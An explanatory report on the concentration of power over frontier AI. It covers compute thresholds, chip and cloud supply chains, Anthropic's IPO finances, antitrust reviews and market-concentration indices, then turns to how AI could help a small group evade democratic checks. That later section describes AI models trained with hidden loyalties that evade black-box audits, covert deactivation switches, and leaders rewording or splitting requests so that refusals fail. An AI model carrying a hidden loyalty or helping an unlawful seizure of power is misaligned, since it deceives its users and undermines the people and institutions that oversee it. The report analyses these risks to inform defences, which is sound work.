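# Concentration of AI power in democracies and the case for and against transnational oversight

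## What do "concentration of AI power" and "transnational oversight" mean?

Concentration of AI power means that a few people, firms or offices decide how to build and use the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) without effective checks by others. A transnational oversight body is any organisation that sets, verifies or enforces rules for AI across borders. The European Union does some of this for its member states, but no organisation does it for the whole world. Interest in a wider body has grown because a handful of companies, most of them in the United States, build the most capable systems, and it is unclear whether elections, courts and competition in one country can keep control of those systems spread out. Critics say a global regulator would slow useful experiments and might gather too much power itself.

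### Frontier models and what they require

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the work of building them. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of task, such as writing text or computer code, generating images or operating a computer, whereas a spam filter or a chess program does only one. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 independent experts, developers build these models in stages. They first collect and clean an enormous amount of text, images and other data. In pre-training, they feed this data through a neural network, a web of simple processing units, and an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections between units, called weights or parameters, whenever the model makes a mistake. Pre-training takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.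 In post-training, developers then refine the model on narrower data and reward good answers, which takes less processing power but more human labour.

That processing power is called compute, whether it is used to train a model or to run one. Engineers often count it in individual arithmetic operations, or FLOP. A developer also needs data, specialised staff and money. The same experts estimate that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Spending continues after training because every question a user asks uses compute, and newer models use more because they work through intermediate steps before they answer.

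Lawmakers need a more precise threshold than "most capable". California set one in SB 53, its 2025 statute on catastrophic risks from AI. According to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a law firm's summary, the statute defines a frontier model as one that took more than 10^26 operations to train, and it puts additional obligations on developers with annual revenues above $500 million. A chip performing 10^15 operations a second without pause would take about 3,200 years to reach 10^26, while a hundred thousand such chips would take less than twelve days, which helps explain why few organisations train models this large.

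California's figure is a compute threshold, which uses the amount of training compute as a proxy for capability and imposes extra duties above a set level. A capability threshold would tie the duties to what the model can do, such as helping a novice build a weapon. That is closer to what worries people but much harder to measure. Training compute is also becoming a worse proxy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that recent gains have come increasingly from post-training and from extra compute at the time of use. Training compute doesn't include the compute a model uses while it answers. According to the National Law Review, California's technology department must review the definitions every year and may recommend changes.

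An open-weight model is one whose developer has published the weights, so anyone with the hardware can run or alter it. The developer of a closed, or proprietary, model keeps the weights private and sells access over the internet, so it can watch for misuse, turn a customer away or withdraw the model. A developer that publishes the weights gives up most of this control, and nobody can recall copies that others have already downloaded. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) roughly compares the two. The panel, a scientific body that the General Assembly set up in 2025, rates outsiders' control over a proprietary model as none and over an open-weight model as medium, since they can adapt it but cannot reproduce it. It rates the developer's ability to limit misuse as almost none for open-weight models and as the maximum available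 for proprietary ones, though it considers even that insufficient.

### Market share, control and political power

People who complain about "concentration" in AI may mean that there are few sellers, that few people decide what the technology does, or that a few people can impose their will on everyone else. People often raise these complaints together, but the remedies differ.

Economists call a market concentrated when it has few sellers. The United Nations panel reports that a single company holds 80% or more of the world market at several steps of the AI supply chain. Its examples are ASML, the Dutch maker of the machines that print the finest circuits on chips; TSMC, which manufactures leading-edge chips in East Asia; and NVIDIA, which designs AI chips in the United States.

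Control over the technology means deciding what data goes into a model, which requests it refuses, who may use it, and how dangerous it must be before its maker holds it back. The panel observes that private firms now make many of these decisions and define their own risk thresholds without external verification. A country that gains more AI by building data centres at home does not necessarily gain more control over it. *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN's Vision Entrenches It* (McNeil, 2026) describes a country whose own firms build domestic data centres but still rely on NVIDIA chips, Microsoft and Amazon cloud services and OpenAI models.

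Political power is broader than either. In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Stead and Hobbs define power as an actor's ability to get the outcomes it favours, even when others resist. They adapt this definition from the sociologist Max Weber.

Power can be concentrated in the economic sense but not the political one. ASML, for example, dominates the market for its chipmaking machines and can charge high prices for them. But it cannot pass a law, jail a critic or disregard a Dutch court, and it does not control the output of models trained on chips made with its machines. Political power can also be concentrated when the AI market is competitive. A government could buy AI from ten competing suppliers and use it to watch and punish its opponents.

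Market power can nevertheless turn into political power. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on chokepoints in the AI supply chain, draws on two older accounts of how this happens. Luigi Zingales argued in 2017 that a dominant firm can afford to buy political influence and has good reason to want it, so market power and political power reinforce each other. Albert Hirschman described a similar process between states in 1945, in which a large country steers trade toward smaller partners and then exploits their dependence. At the start of the AI supply chain, one country may refine nearly all of a raw material and exercise its power through export licences rather than prices.

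Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, argues that concentration is already turning market power into a form of private governance, because large firms come to set the conditions in which people exercise rights such as privacy or access to an effective remedy. His evidence is a narrative review of existing work, which can illustrate this change but not measure its extent, and he grants that concentration does not in itself establish a violation of rights. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly argues that concentration alone does not establish permanent disempowerment, and that anyone who predicts such disempowerment has to explain how influence becomes harmful and why the available means of correction fail.

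That is a sensible burden of proof, and Stead and Hobbs build something like it into their definition of the extreme case. AI must enable one actor or a small group to acquire power, they must use that power to severely disempower a majority of people, and the result must become so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. The last condition is a form of lock-in, an arrangement so hard to reverse that its errors persist. Many worrying concentrations of power fall well short of this definition. For example, a company that alone decides who gets access to a powerful medical or military model has a great deal of power over AI, even if the next election or a rival's next product could take it away.

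### Why democratic checks depend on refusal

Democratic checks are the institutions and people able to refuse, review or reverse a decision: voters, legislatures, courts, the press, officials, employees and rivals. Constitutions describe the formal powers, but those powers work only if many people act on them. A court order against a ministry takes effect because clerks, police officers and the ministry's staff obey the court rather than the minister. A newspaper can expose an illegal programme because someone inside the programme is willing to talk.

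Leaders have always needed this kind of cooperation. Stead and Hobbs point out that heads of state have relied on generals, intelligence services and senior officials who could turn on them, and that company leaders have relied on boards and executives. Ordinary people have also had leverage through their labour, spending and military service. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, employed 130,000 people at its peak, according to *Extreme power concentration*, an analysis by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours. Anyone who needs that many workers has to convince them that the work is good, or at least tolerable. Governments also have a financial reason to look after their citizens, since healthy and contented people produce more, pay more tax and rebel less.

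The number of people who can refuse matters because one person's refusal is easy to work around. An employer can replace an engineer who resigns over an order, but would struggle to replace the whole department. Refusal can also be undemocratic, as when an army disobeys an elected government. The ability to refuse protects a democracy when it is spread among many people who have different interests and answer to a common law. If AI systems took over the work of clerks, engineers and soldiers, a leader would need the consent of far fewer people, and 80,000 Hours argues that strikes and uprisings would then lose their force.

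### International, supranational and transnational

The legal differences between cross-border bodies come down largely to who belongs to them and how a rule comes to bind a state.

The members of an international body are states, and its rules bind only those that consent to them, usually by ratifying a treaty.

A supranational body can bind a member state that objects. In the European Union, the standard example, once a majority of member governments and the European Parliament adopt a regulation, it also applies in countries whose governments voted against it. A member gives its general consent when it joins, and if it cannot change a rule, it can escape it by leaving the Union, as the United Kingdom did in 2020.

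Transnational arrangements include parties other than states, such as firms and private standard-setters. At the Internet Engineering Task Force, engineers, many of them from technology companies, write the technical standards that computers use to exchange data. The group can't compel anyone to follow its standards, but manufacturers do because equipment that doesn't meet them may not connect to anything. Such private standards can become compulsory later, when a legislature writes them into law or a large customer writes them into contracts.

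"Transnational oversight body" here covers all of these, because real organisations mix them. McNeil calls the United Nations institutionally incapable of passing binding resolutions that might redistribute control over AI. This is true of the General Assembly, whose resolutions on such matters are recommendations. The Security Council can bind states, but any of its five permanent members can veto a decision. The United States and China, where nearly all the leading developers are, both hold a veto, so in practice McNeil is right about the countries that matter most.

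Bodies of the same kind can also have different powers. One might only write standards, another might carry out verification (outside checks on whether a state or company does what it has declared), and a third might be able to punish. In September 2026 a group of 22 political leaders signed the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which asks UN member states to explore an international institution able to set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds. The leaders do not ask for a power to punish or say whether the institution's standards would bind a state that objected. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that governments would still have to negotiate the thresholds and any mandatory testing.

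### The dilemma, and two kinds of experiment

Power over the most capable AI may concentrate in a few companies and the one or two governments able to command them if the AI stays in their hands. States could instead hand the AI to a single global authority, but power may then concentrate in that authority, with no rival outside it to turn to. 80,000 Hours describes the same problem at the national level, where more government oversight of AI companies could make it harder for a company to seize power but easier for government officials to do so.

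Spreading AI as widely as possible is not an obvious solution, because it is unclear whether anyone could then monitor dangerous capabilities. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* concludes that neither concentration nor wide diffusion is automatically safe. 80,000 Hours concedes that some concentration could reduce other dangers, since a sole developer would feel no competitive pressure to skimp on safety and fewer people would have access to tools for making weapons. Both halves of the dilemma are claims about what may happen, and the strength of the second depends on the authority's powers. An inspectorate that can only publish its findings has little power over anyone, but it may also prevent little.

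Critics also argue that global oversight would curb experimentation, either with new AI systems or with different rules. Developers experiment with systems when they build models, release them and find out what they are good for. Those who want the most freedom to do this favour permissionless innovation, the policy that people may try new technology without prior approval and that society deals with any harms afterwards. Governments experiment with rules when they pass different laws and can compare the results. California bases duties on training compute and revenue, while the European Union will require providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents.

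The United Nations panel describes the variety of current laws as fragmentation, with contradictory rules and extra compliance costs. A defender of local rule-making could describe the same variety as a set of experiments. But people can learn from experiments only if someone records the results, and the panel also found that the real-world effectiveness of existing governance instruments is rarely measured.

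Oversight could affect the two kinds of experiment in opposite ways. A world regulator with one light set of rules would let developers try almost anything, but it would end the comparison between different rules. If fifty countries each had a different and very strict licensing law, that comparison would continue, but developers could try very little.

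## Why is frontier AI made by so few companies?

A developer that wants to experiment at the frontier has to pay most of the cost before it has any customers. Economists call this a fixed cost because it stays the same whether ten people or ten million use the product. The cost of serving one more user is the marginal cost. When fixed costs are high and marginal costs are low, big sellers can undercut small ones.

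### Fixed costs and the advantage of size

Anthropic, the US company that develops the Claude models, disclosed its computing costs in 2026 when it filed to sell shares to the public. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* reports that the company took in $16.29 billion in the first half of the year and spent $8.95 billion on compute. Only $2.38 billion of that went to serving paying customers, and the outlet estimates that training, research and internal use took at least $5.93 billion. After serving costs, Anthropic kept about 85 cents of each dollar of revenue, up from 12 cents a year earlier. Marketing and fees to sales partners reduced the 85 cents to 66.

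High fixed costs favour large developers, as an invented example shows. Two developers each spend $6 billion a year on research and training, charge each customer $100 and spend $15 serving each one. The first has 200 million customers, so its fixed costs are $30 per customer and its total costs are $45. The second has 50 million customers and total costs of $135 per customer, so it loses money on a product that may be just as good. It needs about 71 million customers to break even at $100, and the first developer can raise that number by cutting its own price to $60, which the second would have to match to compete on price. The first would still make a profit at $60.

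Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra analyse these costs in *Concentrating Intelligence* (2025), an article in *Economic Policy*. *Artificial Intelligence* summarises their argument as saying that economies of scale and scope in compute, data and talent give the market for general-purpose models a structural tendency toward concentration. The example above is an economy of scale. An economy of scope arises when one firm can make several products more cheaply than separate firms could. A developer that has paid for a general-purpose model can sell it to programmers, law firms and hospitals at little extra cost each time, while a company that serves only hospitals has to recover the whole cost of its model from them.

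Their conclusion is about a tendency, and other forces work against it. Models go out of date quickly, so the leader has to pay the fixed cost again for each generation, and a rival gets a new chance each time. But the rival also needs the money and the chips.

### Chips and the short chain behind them

Even a company with enough money usually has to wait for compute. Anthropic usually books its capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss*. When customers wanted more than it had booked, it bought $5 billion of short-term capacity at a much higher price than under its long contracts. A newcomer with cash but no reservations would have to wait or pay the higher short-term price for all of its compute.

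Few companies can expand the supply. An AI accelerator, a chip specialised for the arithmetic that neural networks need, goes through several steps. Engineers lay it out with design software, a factory prints the circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, and a packaging plant joins the processor to stacks of very fast memory. *Artificial Intelligence* gives these shares, mostly for 2025:

| Step | Who holds the market |
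|---|---|
| Chip design software | Three firms, 74% |
| Extreme ultraviolet printing machines | ASML, 100% |
| Manufacture of leading-edge processors | Factories in Taiwan, 92% |
| High-bandwidth memory | Three firms, 100%; the largest about 57% |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC, about 90% |
| AI accelerators | One firm, about 86% |

The production step with the least capacity limits how many accelerators can be made. If packaging plants can assemble only a million a year, doubling the output of memory produces no extra accelerators.

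The paper also distinguishes between an input that becomes expensive and one that becomes unavailable. When an input's price rises, the product's cost rises in proportion to the input's share of that cost. Gallium, a metal used in chips, makes up a negligible share. If that share were a thousandth, doubling the price of gallium would add about 0.1% to the cost of a chip. But a manufacturer that can't get gallium can't make the chip at any price. China produces about 99% of the world's primary gallium, and in 2024 it banned gallium exports to the United States. A lack of electricity can also delay a project regardless of price, since a typical new power plant in the United States now waits about five years to connect to the grid.

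None of this fully explains why there are so few *developers*. A dominant chip designer would normally prefer many customers to a few, because each would have less bargaining power. A bottleneck upstream reduces the number of firms downstream when the supplier has a reason to favour some of them, such as owning part of one or competing with another. Economists call it foreclosure when a firm uses its control of an essential input to shut out rivals.

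### Suppliers that are also investors and rivals

Cloud companies, which rent out computing over the internet, have reasons of both kinds. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together received 67% of worldwide business spending on cloud infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026, according to CRN's *Cloud Market Share Q2 2026*. Their combined share was 63% in the third quarter of 2025 and 61% two years earlier, according to Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025). These figures cover every kind of business computing, so they are only a rough guide to who controls the compute for AI.

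Anthropic increasingly relies on Google, Amazon and Microsoft to sell Claude through their clouds. These sales made up 48% of its revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*. The cloud company bills the customer, keeps a fee and can see Anthropic's prices, while also selling its own AI models. Anthropic acknowledges in a filing that the three companies could favour their own models.

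Building frontier AI has become very expensive. Anthropic has committed to spending about $895.4 billion, nearly all of it on compute and infrastructure, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*. Broadcom, which supplies AI chips, accounts for about $161 billion of the total in equipment leases, Google for about $121 billion, the AI unit of Elon Musk's SpaceX for up to $120.5 billion, and Amazon for about $110 billion. Anthropic must pay Amazon a minimum amount even if it doesn't use the capacity.

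Some of the money that frontier AI companies spend on chips and data centres comes from their suppliers. Just before Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026, AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC bought $26 billion of its stock in a private sale, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026). Together, these companies design accelerators, make memory, manufacture and package chips, and rent out data centres. Rijo's *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (2026) reports that Broadcom also finances the rent on Anthropic's chips through $42 billion of notes. The interest is added to the debt instead of being paid in cash, and at 9% a year a debt grows by more than half in five years.

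A start-up without suppliers' backing will struggle to match such terms. But the same deals may have added a competitor, since Anthropic might not have been able to challenge OpenAI or Google without outside money on this scale.

The investors also have less formal control than their spending might suggest. Amazon's stake in Anthropic cannot exceed 12%, its shares carry no votes and it has no seat on the board, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO*. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that seven co-founders control 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters through a company they own. A trust whose members have no financial stake can elect a majority of the directors. The suppliers' influence comes mainly from contracts, which makes it difficult to address under competition law.

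### What competition authorities found

In January 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) published a staff report on partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers. It had ordered companies to provide information for the study, which it can do without accusing them of wrongdoing. The study covered Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The three partnerships involved more than $20 billion of investment by then, according to the FTC. The staff found that the cloud companies had gained equity in the developers, a share of their revenue, and certain rights of consultation, control and exclusivity. The staff warned that the partnerships could affect other firms' access to computing resources and engineering talent.

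Lina Khan, then the commission's chair, said the partnerships could create lock-in and deprive start-ups of key inputs, according to PYMNTS's *FTC Issues Staff Report on AI Partnerships*. Ferguson (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, agreed with only part of the report, and Commissioner Melissa Holyoak joined him. Ferguson became chairman within days. The report studied possible harms, and it neither established that a company had broken the law nor changed any contract.

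In December 2023, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) invited comments on whether Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI counted as a merger. It closed the case, *Microsoft / OpenAI partnership merger inquiry*, in March 2025 because the partnership did not qualify for investigation. The CMA found that Microsoft had not moved from "material influence" over OpenAI to "de facto control" of it, a distinction made in British law. It added that this did not mean the partnership raised no competition concerns, according to National Technology News' *UK competition regulator drops probe into Microsoft-OpenAI partnership*. The law firm Macfarlanes points out that the inquiry took 15 months, mostly to decide whether the CMA had jurisdiction, and that the companies changed important terms of the partnership in the meantime.

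The European Commission had reached a similar view in 2024. Margrethe Vestager, then its competition commissioner, said that Microsoft had not acquired lasting control of OpenAI, though officials would ask more questions about exclusivity clauses.

Merger law covers changes of control, but a developer can depend heavily on a supplier that doesn't control it. The British and European decisions therefore don't settle whether developers are dependent on their suppliers. The partnerships have also grown since the authorities studied them. When the FTC reported, all three together had involved $20 billion of investment. Anthropic's minimum commitment to Amazon alone is now more than five times that amount, although it is future spending rather than investment.

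### How concentrated is the market?

Competition authorities usually answer this question with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. They square each firm's percentage share of the market and add up the results, so large firms count for much more than small ones. Take an invented market in which four firms have shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10%:

40² + 30² + 20² + 10² = 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000

If the two largest merge, their joint share is 70%:

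70² + 20² + 10² = 4,900 + 400 + 100 = 5,400

Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score. In the invented market, the merger reduces that number from 3.3 to 1.9. Under US merger guidelines since 2023, a market above 1,800 is highly concentrated, and a merger that raises the index there by more than 100 points is presumed to harm competition. This market was already far above 1,800 before the merger, which added 2,400 points.

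The real market for models scores much lower. *Artificial Intelligence* calculates an index of 1,149 from usage on OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many models, where the largest provider had a 19% share in July 2026. Nearly nine firms of equal size would produce the same score. Cloud infrastructure scores 1,410 on the 2025 shares. The later combined share of 67% would give at least about 1,500, even if the three companies split it equally. Memory scores 4,174, advanced packaging 8,100, and ASML's machines the maximum of 10,000. The paper concludes that people worried about concentration have wrongly focused on models rather than on the inputs needed to make them.

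That conclusion is right about chips but too reassuring about models. OpenRouter's customers are unusual because they can switch between models easily, and nobody knows how well they represent the big companies that buy through a cloud account. The paper also gives an index of about 490, based on how many frontier models each organisation released. But its sample for 2025 contains 164 models, far more than could be among the most capable at any one time, and the index gives the weaker ones the same weight as the best.

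The index has limitations even with perfect data. It treats Google and Anthropic as separate competitors, although Google owns part of Anthropic, supplies its chips and sells its product. It cannot show whether a firm grew by making a better product or by shutting out competitors, a point the economist Carl Shapiro has stressed. Its value also depends on whether the analyst counts firms or countries. When *Artificial Intelligence* groups developers by nationality, the index rises from about 2,977 in 2023 to a provisional 5,539 in 2026, because the United States and China dominate.

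### Frequent changes of lead

The best evidence against a coming monopoly is that no company has kept the lead for long. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, counts 17 changes of lead between February 2024 and June 2026, or about one every seven weeks. It estimates that open-weight models are only about four months behind the best closed ones, and finds that the price of a given level of capability is falling fast.

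Anthropic's accounts show how much a small difference in quality can matter. Its revenue growth slowed from about 144% in the second quarter of 2026 to 47% in the third, when revenue rose from $11.56 billion to $16.96 billion. The company also returned to an operating loss (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes the slowdown partly to unpopular Claude models and an impressive one from OpenAI. Large customers have not left Anthropic, however, and its existing customers spent roughly nine times as much as a year earlier. Comparable accounts for OpenAI are not public because it filed its listing papers confidentially.

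Falling prices are limited evidence of competition, because a monopolist whose costs fell would often cut its prices too. Anthropic says that its Opus 5.5 model costs about 40% less per task than Opus 5, through a lower price and better efficiency, and that it preserved its margins. Rivals forcing each other's margins down would be stronger evidence, but the share of revenue that Anthropic keeps after serving its customers has gone up.

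Open-weight models limit what a leading developer can charge for older capabilities, and they let customers keep working if a developer withdraws access. But someone who downloads a model still has to rent chips to run it and has no say over the next model, whose developer can stop publishing weights at any time.

Suppose five equally matched firms keep overtaking each other indefinitely. Five shares of 20% give a concentration index of 2,000, which already counts as highly concentrated in the United States. The rivalry would still be very valuable, because it would hold down prices and let a customer refused by one firm try four others. Rivals can also expose each other's failures. But five management teams would make the most important decisions about frontier AI, and many of them would depend on the same chip designer, the same factories in Taiwan and the same three cloud providers. The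 lead could change hands every seven weeks without anyone outside this group gaining influence over how the models are built, so power would remain concentrated in the sense that matters for democratic checks.

### What could make a lead last

One possible reason is feedback from users. A developer trains its model on users' corrections and ratings, which improves the model and attracts more users. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) describes this loop mathematically. In this account, whether several firms can coexist depends on the ratio η/μ, where η is how strongly usage data improves the model and μ is how fast that data loses its value. Above a critical ratio, the market tips toward a natural monopoly, which arises from the technology even if no firm behaves unfairly.

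If μ, the rate at which data loses value, is 50% a quarter, a firm that collects a steady amount never has more than two quarters' worth in stock, and a newcomer can catch up within a year or so. If μ is only 5%, the stock builds up toward twenty quarters' worth. The paper argues that early models, trained on static public text, had a low η, and that training on human feedback and AI-generated data raises it. This result is theoretical. The frequent changes of lead suggest that the real market had not tipped by mid-2026, though they cannot show how close it was.

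Revenue helps a leading firm more directly, since the firm can use it to reserve more chips and train a better model. AI may now be strengthening this loop by doing part of the research. Anthropic says that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to its codebase in September 2026. That figure only measures who wrote the code, and research could still move slowly if the team has to wait for experiments to finish or for people to check the results. Thezvi reads Anthropic's filing as a bet on using AI to improve AI as far as possible, and as a warning to investors that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it fails to do so.

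Using AI to speed up AI research may not make a lead permanent. Suppose we measure capability in months of ordinary progress, so that a laboratory without AI help gains one unit a month. The leader is at 4 and its rival is at 0. If a model at level 4 doubles the speed of research, the leader now gains two units a month, while the rival needs four months to reach level 4. By then the leader is at 12, and the gap has grown from 4 units to 8. But the rival now works at double speed too, so it reaches 12 after another four months and is still four months behind the leader.

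Automated research can therefore widen the gap in capability without lengthening the delay, as long as the rival gets the same boost when it reaches the same level. A wider gap may be dangerous in itself, because the leader could do more with its four-month lead. The delay grows only if something keeps the rival from getting the full boost. The leader might keep its best model for internal use, so that rivals could not buy access to it or learn from its answers. It might also hold so many of the available chips that a rival with an equally good automated researcher could run far fewer copies and experiments.

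The supply chain matters most for the second route, because developers are reserving chips years in advance. Beyond its existing commitments, Anthropic expects to spend $125 billion to $150 billion on Google's chips for delivery between 2028 and 2031. Contracts like these could secure a developer's lead, but they could also ruin it. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest compute deals would cost an average of $103 billion a year once the capacity arrives, more than twice its annualized second-quarter revenue. If a developer failed under such a burden, the cloud owners that already compete with it would be among the companies best placed to take over the chips.

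## How could AI help a small group escape democratic checks?

A developer with a lasting lead in AI would still have to obey the courts and would need employees, suppliers and customers. A president with access to the best AI would still need officials and soldiers. Several researchers argue that AI could free both from some of these dependencies. 80,000 Hours groups the possibilities into power grabs, economic forces and interference with people's ability to understand events, and reports that experts disagree about which matters most. The three could reinforce each other, because a group that seizes a government can enrich itself, and a rich group can buy influence over what people read.

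No democracy is known to have lost its checks in this way from start to finish. The researchers reason from history, from how institutions work now and from what AI can already do, and their most detailed scenarios are fictional. Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of advanced AI, told the podcast host Zershaaneh Qureshi in December 2025 that she would not be very concerned about extreme concentration of power if AI stayed at its current level forever. She would expect some companies to have a lot of influence, but no more than history has already seen. She worries about future systems that can do most or all human work.

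### Seizing power with fewer accomplices

A coup is an illegal seizure of a government, and its leaders normally need many people to join them or at least not resist. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes three developments that could reduce the number of people needed.

One way is through an AI workforce that follows a leader's instructions even when they are illegal. This could happen without anyone plotting it. A defence ministry that automates its surveillance, logistics and drones might configure the systems to obey whoever is at the top of the chain of command. Human soldiers obey the same person, but they also have a duty to refuse clearly unlawful orders, and the ministry might not build that duty into the systems.

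An AI system could also have a hidden loyalty, so that it appears to serve its users while it advances someone else's aims. A company executive or a foreign spy could plant one during training. If the system helped to train its successors, it could pass the loyalty on to them, and an army could eventually buy a model that had it. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026), researchers built test models with hidden loyalties. Auditors without access to the models' inner workings detected few of the loyalties, while checks of the training data did better. Those models were far from capable of helping to overthrow a government.

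The third development is exclusive access to capabilities such as superhuman hacking or military planning. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a paper on how companies use their models internally, describes a hypothetical case in which an executive and a few trusted researchers have unrestricted access to their company's next model. Outsiders would not know what the model could do, because the company hasn't released it. Without oversight, the group could start using it for personal ends.

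Plotters might already command enough military AI to stage a coup, or they might hack into other people's systems and either disable them or turn them on the government. They may not need a large force. 80,000 Hours notes that a few battalions have sometimes seized power without any technological advantage by persuading the rest of the army not to intervene. It also discusses a more speculative possibility, in which a group with a huge advantage in AI labour talks others into ceding power or secretly builds its own military force.

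According to 80,000 Hours, mature democracies almost never have coups and rarely slide all the way into dictatorship. Whether AI would change this depends on why coups are rare. If plotters can't recruit enough people, AI could remove that obstacle. But coups may also be rare because nearly everyone regards the constitution as legitimate. In that case, a general could take the capital with drones and still find that regional governments, banks and foreign states refuse to deal with him. Both reasons probably matter, and nobody knows how much protection would remain if AI could replace the people a coup needs.

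Rivals with similar systems might also stop a coup. Several companies are close to the frontier, and two branches of the armed forces could buy from different suppliers. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) describes a group of experts who disagree. On their view, which the paper calls the dominance doctrine, AI that automates AI research would turn even a small lead into one that competitors could never close, and the leader could use it to gain overwhelming military strength. But a coup might not require a permanent lead, since a few months might be enough. As the example of two laboratories in the previous section showed, a gap in capability can widen while the follower stays the same number of months behind.

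The dominance doctrine is mainly about conflict between states. A coup takes place inside one country, where the leader's most important opponents are judges, legislators and civil servants, who may have no frontier AI at all. A competing AI company might have an equally good model but no legal authority to use it against the government, and perhaps no wish to. Rival developers therefore protect a democracy only if they let its other institutions use their systems. Similarly, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) recommends that many parties keep access to frontier AI, both within and across countries, and that data centres and chip production be distributed across democratic countries. Amadori and colleagues add a complication for the plotters, since it isn't clear that a state that won an AI race could maintain its own internal stability.

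### How much protection do many officials give?

An illustration with invented figures shows how much the number of people matters. Suppose a leader gives an unlawful order, such as to discard ballots from certain districts, and 50 officials have to carry it out. Each of them independently refuses with a probability of 5%, and a single refusal stops the order. It gets through only if all 50 comply:

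0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.08

That is about 8% of the time. Now suppose that AI systems which always comply take over the work of 45 officials, leaving five people able to refuse:

0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77

The order gets through about 77% of the time, although the remaining officials are exactly as brave as before.

Real officials do not decide independently, because they share bosses, read the same legal advice and watch what their colleagues do. Suppose that half of all unlawful orders come with a convincing legal memo, so nobody refuses them, and that each official refuses the other half with a probability of 10%. The average refusal rate is still 5%, but an order now gets through about 50% of the time with 50 officials and about 80% with five. Having many officials gives much less protection when they all believe the same memo. Filling the offices with the leader's supporters has a similar effect. Officials' influence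 on each other can also work against the leader, because one public refusal can encourage others to refuse who would otherwise have complied.

One refusal may not be enough to stop the order. If it takes three, and the officials again decide independently, the order gets through about 54% of the time with 50 officials and more than 99% of the time with five. Refusals that don't stop the order can still be useful, since each creates a witness who might talk to a judge or a journalist. On average, 50 officials produce 2.5 such witnesses and five produce 0.25.

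The calculation shows that automation can remove a check without anyone changing the law or becoming less honest, as long as the machines always comply. It is not an estimate of how likely a coup is. Nobody has measured the 5%, and it surely varies with the order and the country.

### Systems that refuse unlawful orders

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar propose that developers train AI systems to refuse to help with coups, and that governments require the systems they use to obey the law rather than a particular official. Developers already train models to refuse some requests, such as those for instructions on making weapons, so the idea doesn't require a new kind of technology.

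In the illustration, the 45 officials together would have stopped the order about 90% of the time, because 1 − 0.95⁴⁵ ≈ 0.90. An AI system that refused 90% of unlawful orders would therefore restore all the protection lost to automation. It might do better, because unlike the officials it has no job or family to protect, and a developer could test it on thousands of invented orders before a ministry relied on it.

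If an AI system refuses to help with an illegal plan, a leader can easily reword the request and try again. If each differently worded request independently has a 10% chance of success, at least one in ten attempts will succeed about 65% of the time. A leader who took the same plan to ten human officials would risk a leak each time. Using AI would carry a comparable risk only if the system recorded refused requests and sent them to someone outside the leader's control, such as a court or a legislative committee.

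The leader might also divide the plan into pieces that look harmless. One request might be for a list of polling stations, another for a list of road closures, and a third for a schedule of repairs. Only someone who saw all three would notice that the repairs block the roads to opposition districts on election day. Human staff can have the same problem, although they may talk to each other about their work.

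It is often unclear whether a government order is legal. If a flood closes a third of a country's polling stations, the government may have good reason to postpone the vote, and lawyers may disagree about whether it has the power to do so. An AI system that refused every disputed order could paralyse an elected government, but one that obeyed until a court ruled might help a coup succeed before the ruling came. A sensible rule might be stricter about irreversible actions, but whoever wrote it would gain power over the state. If the developer wrote it, a private company would decide which government orders are too dangerous to obey.

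The most serious weakness is that whoever controls the weights can retrain the model, so its refusals offer little protection against a president who can switch them off. Requiring several institutions to approve changes would help, as would buying systems from different developers, so that one altered model could not do everything. Hadshar also told Qureshi that a well-intentioned company might secretly build in a way to deactivate its systems if a government tried to use them to seize power, and that an audit for hidden loyalties would remove this protection along with the malicious kind. Some people would welcome such a switch, but it would also give the company the private, unaccountable power over a state that the audits are meant to find.

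### When rulers need fewer workers and taxpayers

A small group could gain a great deal of power without breaking any law if it no longer needed most people's work. This argument draws on theories of why rulers accept democracy. In *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy* (2006), the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson describe democracy as the result of a bargain between a rich ruling elite and a poorer majority that can occasionally organise and threaten a revolution. The elite could promise to share its wealth, but people know that it may break the promise once the threat has passed. Extending the vote makes the promise credible because it gives the majority power over future taxes. The elite could use repression instead, but avoids it when it would lose too much by doing so.

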